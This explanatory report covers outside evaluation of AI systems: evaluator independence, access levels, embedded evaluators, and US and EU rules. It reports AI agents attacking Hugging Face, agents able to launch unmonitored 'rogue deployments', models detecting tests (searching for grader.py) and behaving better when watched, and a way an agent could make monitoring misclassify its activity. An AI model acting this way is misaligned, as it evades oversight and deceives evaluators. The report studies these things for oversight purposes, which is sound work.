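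The insurer can't set up a lottery of evaluators on its own, but it can let someone else choose the evaluator. If a large employer wants to offer the agent to its staff, the insurer could name five qualified evaluators and let the employer pick one. For frontier models, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate with developers on the evaluators' behalf.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to let evaluators release their findings and evidence. Developers could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time. The Forum also asks that evaluators have direct contact with the company's board and be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report. The insurer could agree before the work starts that the evaluator will publish a summary,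 whatever the findings.

Gujarat's three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for a factory didn't keep auditors honest, because the factory chose the next auditor and could pick another lenient one. Rotation makes more sense if somebody else chooses the replacement. A non-renewable three-year term would give an evaluator time to learn the insurer's business and no reason to please it in the last year.

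An evaluator that helps design an agent's refusal rules and later tests them is grading its own work. It may also go easy on a client that buys a lot of advice from it. US law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to companies they audit. An AI evaluator can still say what failed and how it will test the repair, but someone else should design the repair, even though the evaluator may understand the fault better than anyone.

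### The dispute over evaluators' ties

In 2026, critics argued that the best-known evaluators of frontier models are too close to the developers, even when the evaluators take no money from them. This criticism intensified that September, when developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives shared this worry. Some critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research.

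METR, which had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, drew the most attention. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a building which also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

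In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects more to the structure of the field than to any individual. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start evaluation groups, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a pollution watchdog with the same links to oil companies.

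METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the developers are well suited to evaluating their models. Excluding all of them would rule out many of the people who understand how the models work.

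The two complaints also concern different errors. Friendship with a developer's staff might make an evaluator lenient. Effective altruists are often more worried about AI than most people, so ties to them might lead an evaluator to overstate a danger. None of these critics shows that a tie changed a finding, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against simple capture. The critics still have a point, because the public can't see what happens inside the developers and needs reasons for trust that don't depend on knowing the evaluators personally.

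The critics' strongest argument is that the rules have gaps. The evaluators wrote their own standard for independence, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum, which one of them founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Bak-Coleman notes that the checklist covers whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they left last month or are discussing a job there. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock-market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the form was still "No". Bak-Coleman knows this because METR disclosed it, although the checklist didn't require it to. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

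Investment from a company's rival can also give an evaluator a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. US heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion but not vote.

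These gaps are easy to close. Evaluators could disclose jobs, job talks, investments and close relationships from the past four years, and exclude the people concerned from the final judgement. Using several evaluators with different backers would help more, especially if they publish their disagreements, as the forum's letter recommends. Replacing research groups with large consultancies would mostly swap social ties for commercial ones. For example, Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many current evaluations lack critical components, but Booz Allen is a technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients itself.

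### An assurance method for ordinary companies

Most of this dispute is about a handful of developers, but Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have designed a method that an outside professional could use at almost any organisation with an AI system. They call it assurance, a term from accounting, because it covers how people built and run the system as well as what the system does.

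At the insurer, an assessor would work through four steps:

1. Identify the people in each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and those affected by the system. For the insurer, these would range from the head of claims to customers.
2. Interview them about every stage, from the original reason for using AI to monitoring after release, and collect the data, code, models and documents.
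3. Grade each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for the process and its outcome. The team may have planned carefully how the agent fits into the call centre's work, for example, and still have made that work slower.
4. Write a report with recommendations and one of four overall ratings.

The lowest rating is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is useful because a company can't get a clean report by withholding its records.

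Kim and colleagues tried the interviews and grading on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already abandoned. Staff said managers had wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and a designer said the team had built something nobody was asking for. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One user wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Test scores alone would not have revealed these problems. Both projects had also lost staff who remembered early decisions, so the researchers recommend an assessment before anyone builds the system, when changes are inexpensive.

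The evidence is still thin. The researchers interviewed 11 people about the two systems and asked six experts for their opinion of the method. They didn't collect data, performance records or documents in either trial, so they tested the claims about process much more than those about outcomes. Some of the funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from a market in AI assurance.

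Experts told the team that the method fits general-purpose AI less well, and that a company building on another company's model would have to change some stages. The insurer can't explain how the developer chose its training data, but it can explain why it wanted an agent, how it tested the agent and who monitors the results.

The method also doesn't settle who chooses and pays the assessor. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party, which could include another department of the same company. An assessor from the insurer's audit department might find the same problems as an outsider, and the report would be useful to the board. But a corporate client or regulator would have good reason to ask for an assessor the insurer didn't pick.

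## What do outside evaluators add for AI developers, and what limits them?

Frontier model developers have their own testing teams but also bring in outside evaluators, partly so that others will believe their results and partly because outsiders notice things that staff miss. How well this works depends a good deal on what the developer lets the evaluators see and how much time it gives them.

### Three jobs for an outsider

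The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes three functions of outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means that outside evaluators check the developer's own tests. They can rerun the tests, review the method, or examine the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. A rerun may uncover a scoring error or show that a slightly different prompt changes the result. A reviewer of the method might ask whether a quiz about dangerous germs measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Each check can miss problems. Reviewing the method alone won't reveal a bug in the test software, and someone who reviews only the reasoning has to rely on documents about how the safeguards are meant to work.

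OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors advised on an experiment with gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. When it launched the model, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it by training it further, so it did this training itself and tested the result. Few organisations outside the big developers could repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with the assessors. It changed its training process in response to their advice, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

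In robustness assessments, outsiders test the developer's claims using methods they choose themselves, including trying to get past a model's safeguards as a criminal would. Before the release of GPT-5, for example, METR measured how long a task the model could complete. OpenAI also counts SecureBio's test of practical virology among such evaluations. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, some without the usual safety measures, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning. If outsiders reach the developer's conclusion by a different method, it is less likely to be the result of a mistake in the developer's own method.

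In supplementation, outsiders give the developer knowledge or capacity it lacks. OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI doesn't use the Forum's labels, and the categories overlap here because the exercise also tested one of OpenAI's claims about novices.

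The Forum calls all of this third-party assessment, but an expert who follows the developer's test design is a second party. A developer may report any of it as "external testing" in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model, so readers have to check who chose the methods.

Outside evaluators can also be cheaper for specialised work. Apollo Research says that developers understand their own training runs far better than it could. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, takes skills that developers don't otherwise need. One outside team can use those skills for several developers, although Apollo notes that this works only if many developers hire such teams.

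METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation only "as appropriate", and OpenAI only when it is "available and feasible", which leaves the decision with the developer. Most outside evaluators have also had to test a version of the model over a remote connection, without seeing how the developer uses or monitors it.

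### METR's report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies might escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared private information, such as how they used the models internally. METR then studied what the models could do, whether they tended to misbehave, and how well the companies monitored them.

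The companies could ask METR to remove particular facts before publication. They could not approve or reject the final report, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article by a campaign group that wants Congress to require such assessments. METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they no longer have to wonder whether each omission hides a bad result.

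Using private records from four named AI companies, METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without any human knowing. The companies would probably not have announced this themselves, and self-assessment rarely produces such unwelcome conclusions.

An automatically generated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says any company could leave the exercise at any point without a public note. If the summary is right, a company that expected a bad finding could have dropped out. Readers can't tell whether a developer missing from the report left, declined to join, or was never invited.

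The report also covered only four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, and came out in May. METR has since done another exercise, covering August to October 2026, which it lists in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### Too little time and too few people

Most outside testing happens in the last days before a release. In July 2026, some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that developers now gave them days instead of weeks. Several testers often shared one connection to the model, with a usage cap.

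A short period of capped access makes rare dangerous behavior easy to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a team can run five hour-long attempts at once, around the clock. In five days it completes 600 attempts. If the model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, the team has a 45 percent chance of seeing it at least once. In four weeks, the team could complete 3,360 attempts, which would raise that chance to about 97 percent.

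Harder tests also cost more, because larger ones use more computing power and some need expensive materials. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

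Money alone won't solve the shortage of qualified people. The Frontier Model Forum says that experts who understand both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity are rare. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, *Scientific American*). Few evaluators could staff such a team. Longer assessments will also take people away from other work, at least until evaluators can hire more.

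Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributes much of outside evaluators' difficulty to developers giving access voluntarily. Evaluators "have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios, so they can't demand another month of testing. OpenAI, for example, has outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. Under its sample contract terms, an unreleased model's answers are confidential, so a tester who finds something alarming before release needs OpenAI's written permission to publish it.

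Voluntary access also puts more open developers at a disadvantage. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that a company that lets evaluators in may face bad publicity or lawsuits over what they find, while a company that refuses access avoids both.

### When the model recognises the test

More testing time won't help much if the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) calls this detection "evaluation awareness". A model that can deceive and can distinguish tests from real use may look harmless in every test and act differently afterwards.

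In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Apollo's chief executive reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested at a rate of 1 to 2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for experimental models with more recent training. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to see how the test scored them. Models also did more covert harm when researchers directly reduced their awareness, and less when researchers increased it. This is stronger evidence than the percentages because it suggests that awareness itself improves a model's behaviour in tests.

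A model's answers may depend on who appears to be testing it. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

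In-house teams have this problem too, but they can compare a model's behaviour in tests with the records of its ordinary work inside the company. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer shares the records. METR recommends that assessors examine a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have hidden evidence of worse behaviour.

Chiodo would go further and sample how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this doesn't help anyone foresee problems. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to use both sampling and testing. Records of ordinary use show whether the model acts in real work as it did in the tests, and tests can put the model in situations that real work hasn't produced yet.

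### How much access is enough?

When a developer says that outsiders had "access" to a model, the word may refer to very different arrangements. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access so that developers, evaluators and governments can specify which they mean.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be enough |
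|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Put questions to it and read the answers, sometimes with its reasoning | Minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial information | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 ("white-box") | See all of its internal workings and train it further | Comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

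They think the levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code doesn't explain what each standard means in practice.

Deeper access should reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators can rerun tests and understand odd results. In some research, testers who could see inside a model attacked it more effectively than testers who could only ask it questions. Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. A model's output probabilities can reveal its size and design, and someone could misuse a version that refuses nothing. The developer can limit these risks by letting evaluators run approved analyses through a controlled connection, without handing over the model.

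Charnock and colleagues treat the time evaluators get separately from their access to the model and information about it, and all three are worth asking about. They found that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A team with full access for three days may learn less than one that can only query the model but has a month.

### Evaluators inside the company

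In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that even perfect access to a finished model would come too late. It points out that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so no check of the final version could have caught the attack. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after an alarm. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it has been preparing to become such an evaluator.

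The best evidence for Apollo's view comes from METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found that an agent could change one setting to make the monitoring software misclassify its activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would check that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and a tester with only a remote connection to the model could not have found it.

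On-site evaluation can also be safer for the developer. Remote evaluators need passwords and connections that a thief could exploit, while on-site evaluators can use the company's own computers in a locked room. Bank and nuclear inspectors have long worked on site.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four agreements in November. Two of the evaluators have described their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

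| Evaluator and host | Date | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | Three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July and August 2026 | Six days | How agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Four months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or human control |
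| Transluce at OpenAI | From December 2026 | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Working on site doesn't guarantee outside evaluators good access. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

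Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. It will see raw reasoning from a handful of models, a selection of OpenAI's private tests, and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

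OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot doesn't keep Altman's promise, which is hard to dispute on the published terms. The pilots could still be useful, since METR found a serious flaw with one person working for three weeks.

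Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay permanently, see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would have to give a reason for each request it refused.

### What embedding does to independence

Evaluators who work inside a company learn more about it by talking to the people there, but they may also come to like those people and become lenient. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because nobody can make sense of a million files alone.

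Other professions manage this risk without giving up site visits. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator could also ask colleagues who never visit the site to review the evidence and the draft report, since they have no friendships there that might influence their judgment.

Contract terms may limit an outside evaluator's independence more than friendship with the developer's staff does. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control of its report. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, supplies the computers, and can ask Transluce to remove private information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious restriction, because the main argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that dangers arise there before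 a model is released.

The pilot has some safeguards against this. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Transluce will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter test of independence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Evaluators need freedom to judge and publish, the means to run and repeat their tests, and enough stability to keep going. In the 12 AI evaluation projects they studied in Africa, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access behind them were never more than partly independent. By this standard, Transluce's six weeks of work on OpenAI's equipment was at most partly independent.

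An evaluator's lack of full independence matters less when the aim is to find faults. OpenAI will benefit if Transluce discovers a gap in its alignment tests, regardless of how much is published. When the aim is to assure the public, what evaluators are allowed to publish matters more than where they work. An embedded evaluator who can't report on the most important models may give the public less assurance than a remote evaluator who can publish everything.

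### Do the findings change anything?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, tries to measure how often developers respond to outside findings. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

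Most of these findings didn't require a fix. The researchers picked out 211 that reported a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 percent), they found no public response from the company that was specific and proportionate to the risk.

A company counts as having responded only if it publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. This excludes developers that fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without mentioning who had found the fault. Some silence is sensible, since a detailed account of a new safeguard can help people get around it. The company may also have fixed the problem in its next model, already known about it, or had good reason to think the finding was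 wrong.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common these cases are. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 57 percent of the significant risks instead of 14 percent. The study therefore can't show how often developers ignore warnings, only that the public usually can't check whether they do. That is a problem in itself when companies cite outside testing as a reason to trust them.

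The count also leaves out findings that never became public. In some cases, an evaluator may have reported a fault privately and the developer may have fixed it before release. In others, the developer may not have allowed the evaluator to publish the results. These omissions skew the figure in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

Casper also co-wrote both papers by Charnock and colleagues that call for deeper access, so he was not neutral on the question. That is a reason to look closely at how the researchers classified findings as significant and responses as proportionate, because both take judgement.

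Outside evaluators have clearly changed what developers did in some cases. The study found adequate responses to 25 significant findings. The reviewers of gpt-oss changed OpenAI's method, although a better test isn't a safeguard and might not count as a response under the study's definition. Just preparing for an outside investigation helped Anthropic, whose fourth break-in came to light while staff were gathering material for METR.

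Findings can also influence governments. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 hazards in some way, but only one case led to binding action. More action may follow, as METR's recent assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research has led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR.

Developers could settle much of this argument by publishing what they do with each finding. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer put one senior employee in charge of the response, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report its progress periodically. Where details would help an attacker, the developer could publish only that it has fixed the problem and that the evaluator has tested the fix. A company that builds on the developer's model can ask for the same information before it signs a contract. The insurer, for instance, could pick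 the three most serious outside findings about a model and ask its supplier what has changed since.

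## When must a company use an outside evaluator?

Most companies can still decide whether to use an outside evaluator. The biggest American developers have promised to hire one, and Illinois will require large developers to do so from 2028. The European Union requires an outside check for a few kinds of AI system. A company that builds products on other people's models usually has no such duty, unless it works in a field where regulators can already order outside reviews.

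### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

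1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that repairs happen.

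Under the accord, internal and external evaluation are therefore complements. A developer can't hire an auditor instead of building its own team, because much of the auditor's job is to check what insiders do.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

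| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for its internal controls, and "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a developer could sign a contract on 31 December and still have no findings by the summer. The promise is still firmer than the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which companies only had to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate".

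The accord also leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, and outside checks on their work. She runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from such rules.

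The gap exists regardless of who points it out. Anthropic could presumably name Accenture, one of its biggest customers, as its auditor. The accord also accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, which may do very different work. An auditor could confirm that a company has a monitoring procedure without ever trying to get past the monitor, as METR's employee did at Anthropic.

### The European code of practice

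The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it lets developers do the testing themselves. The rule on outside evaluators comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that decline, as Meta did in 2025, have to show compliance in some other way.

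Developers that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been through the full assessment.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

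The exception for safer models is sensible, because a minor update rarely justifies another round of outside testing. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and a small change can have unexpected effects. The exception for failed searches could matter more, because few people are qualified to do this work. A developer that offers evaluators three days and a modest fee might well get no suitable applicants. The EU's AI Office, which receives the developer's report on each model, would have to judge whether the search was serious.

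### State laws for developers

Illinois has gone further than the accord or the code by making outside audits compulsory. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an annual independent audit covering how they deal with catastrophic risks. Edinger (2026) reported in June, in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, that the bill, SB 315, had passed with broad support. The governor signed it on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

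The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no body to approve them. Financial independence may also be hard to define if the developer pays for the audit, and the definition will matter a good deal to firms that hope to sell consulting to the same developer.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators. Large developers only have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks.

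### When a company can assess itself under the AI Act

The rules for companies that deploy AI depend on the system's purpose. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit, and pricing life and health insurance. Before a system for one of these uses goes into use, its "provider" must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. An insurer that builds an agent on another company's model can therefore be the provider of that agent.

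| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses on the list, including hiring, credit scoring and life insurance pricing | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify faces in a crowd or read emotions, if the provider has fully applied the EU's official technical standards | The provider, or an outside body if the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems that don't fully follow those standards, or for which no standards exist | An outside body |
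| AI that is a safety part of a product already subject to outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The body that assesses the product |

For a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management, compares the system's technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built and monitors the system as those documents describe. The requirements include risk management, suitable data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies. It has to repeat the assessment after a substantial change, which might well include switching to a different underlying model.

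The outside bodies are called "notified bodies", and national authorities check their competence and independence before allowing them to do this work. However, the provider of a biometric system can generally choose which notified body to use and pays for the assessment. The same arrangement went badly wrong with Gujarat's pollution auditors. The official checks on notified bodies should help, but they may not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors were also certified.

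The original timetable applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the current text of the Act before planning around any of these dates. Whichever dates apply, leaving the work until the deadline would be unwise, because a provider can't easily reconstruct two years of missing test records.

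The insurer's household claims agent isn't on the high-risk list, so the insurer doesn't even need to do a formal self-assessment. If it later built a system to price life insurance for individuals, it would have to assess that system but could do so itself. The insurer might need a notified body only if it planned to verify claims by a method such as reading customers' emotions from their voices or faces.

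### Cities, regulators and customers

Local rules can be stricter than national ones. Since 2023, New York City employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have needed a bias audit done by an independent auditor within the past year, and have had to publish a summary of it. The audit compares how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees, so the employer has to test that separately.

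Outside reviews were normal in financial services long before language models. Kalkar and colleagues describe the "skilled person" reviews of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order a firm to have an independent expert examine its activities at the firm's expense. If many of a British insurer's customers complained about refused claims, the regulator could presumably order a review of those refusals, whether a person or an AI agent had made them. Keeping transcripts and test results would help the insurer limit the cost, since it would be paying by the day and the expert would otherwise have to start from nothing.

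Customers can also demand an outside assessment that the law doesn't require. Desai mentions a new product from the American accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a common type of report on how a firm protects data, with technical tests that assessors run on AI agents every quarter. A corporate client might require such a report before buying the insurer's service. The insurer should ask what the tests cover before paying for the report.

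### Who checks the checkers?

An accreditation body can accredit an assessor after reviewing its methods, staff and independence. If an accredited audit firm certifies the insurer against ISO/IEC 42001, the accreditation body has checked the audit firm, not the insurer or the agent. Accreditation gives a buyer some assurance that the firm follows a recognised procedure, but it works best when experts already agree on what that procedure should be.

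Several American lawmakers want to go further and have government approve "independent verification organisations". Kalkar and colleagues compare the laws and proposals as they stood in October 2026:

| Law or proposal | Status | What it does or would do | Who approves the verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Gives verifiers an official designation, which they need by 2028; no company has to use them | Government Operations Agency |
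| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Sets up a register of AI auditors, who must join by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Tries out up to five verifiers, which companies can use voluntarily | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Offers verifiers a voluntary licence, which they can lose if they stop being independent | Attorney General |
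| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Has licensed verifiers audit frontier models twice a year, protects them from most lawsuits, and overrides some state laws | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Makes very large frontier developers undergo an assessment every six months | Department of Commerce |

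A deploying company could use California's or Connecticut's verifiers but wouldn't have to. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether such verifiers would be useful. Of the schemes in the table, the two federal proposals come closest to taking the choice away from companies, and both are about catastrophic risks from frontier models.

The argument for licensing evaluators is that it would answer Desai's question about who qualifies. A government could refuse a licence to an evaluator that depends on a developer for business, and withdraw the licence of one that files careless reports. Buyers with little expertise would also have a list of licensed evaluators to choose from.

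### Objections to licensing

The most basic objection to licensing is that a licence can't make an unreliable test reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often don't measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Licensed verifiers may have to keep running outdated tests if governments fix the methods too early, but two of them may reach opposite conclusions about the same model if the methods are left open. As a compromise, governments could license people and procedures now, with requirements such as disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing test plans, and leave the choice of tests flexible.

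Timing is another difficulty, because each new version needs its own review. If a developer released a model every two months, an assessment every six months would leave most releases unreviewed. More frequent assessments would require many more evaluators than there are now.

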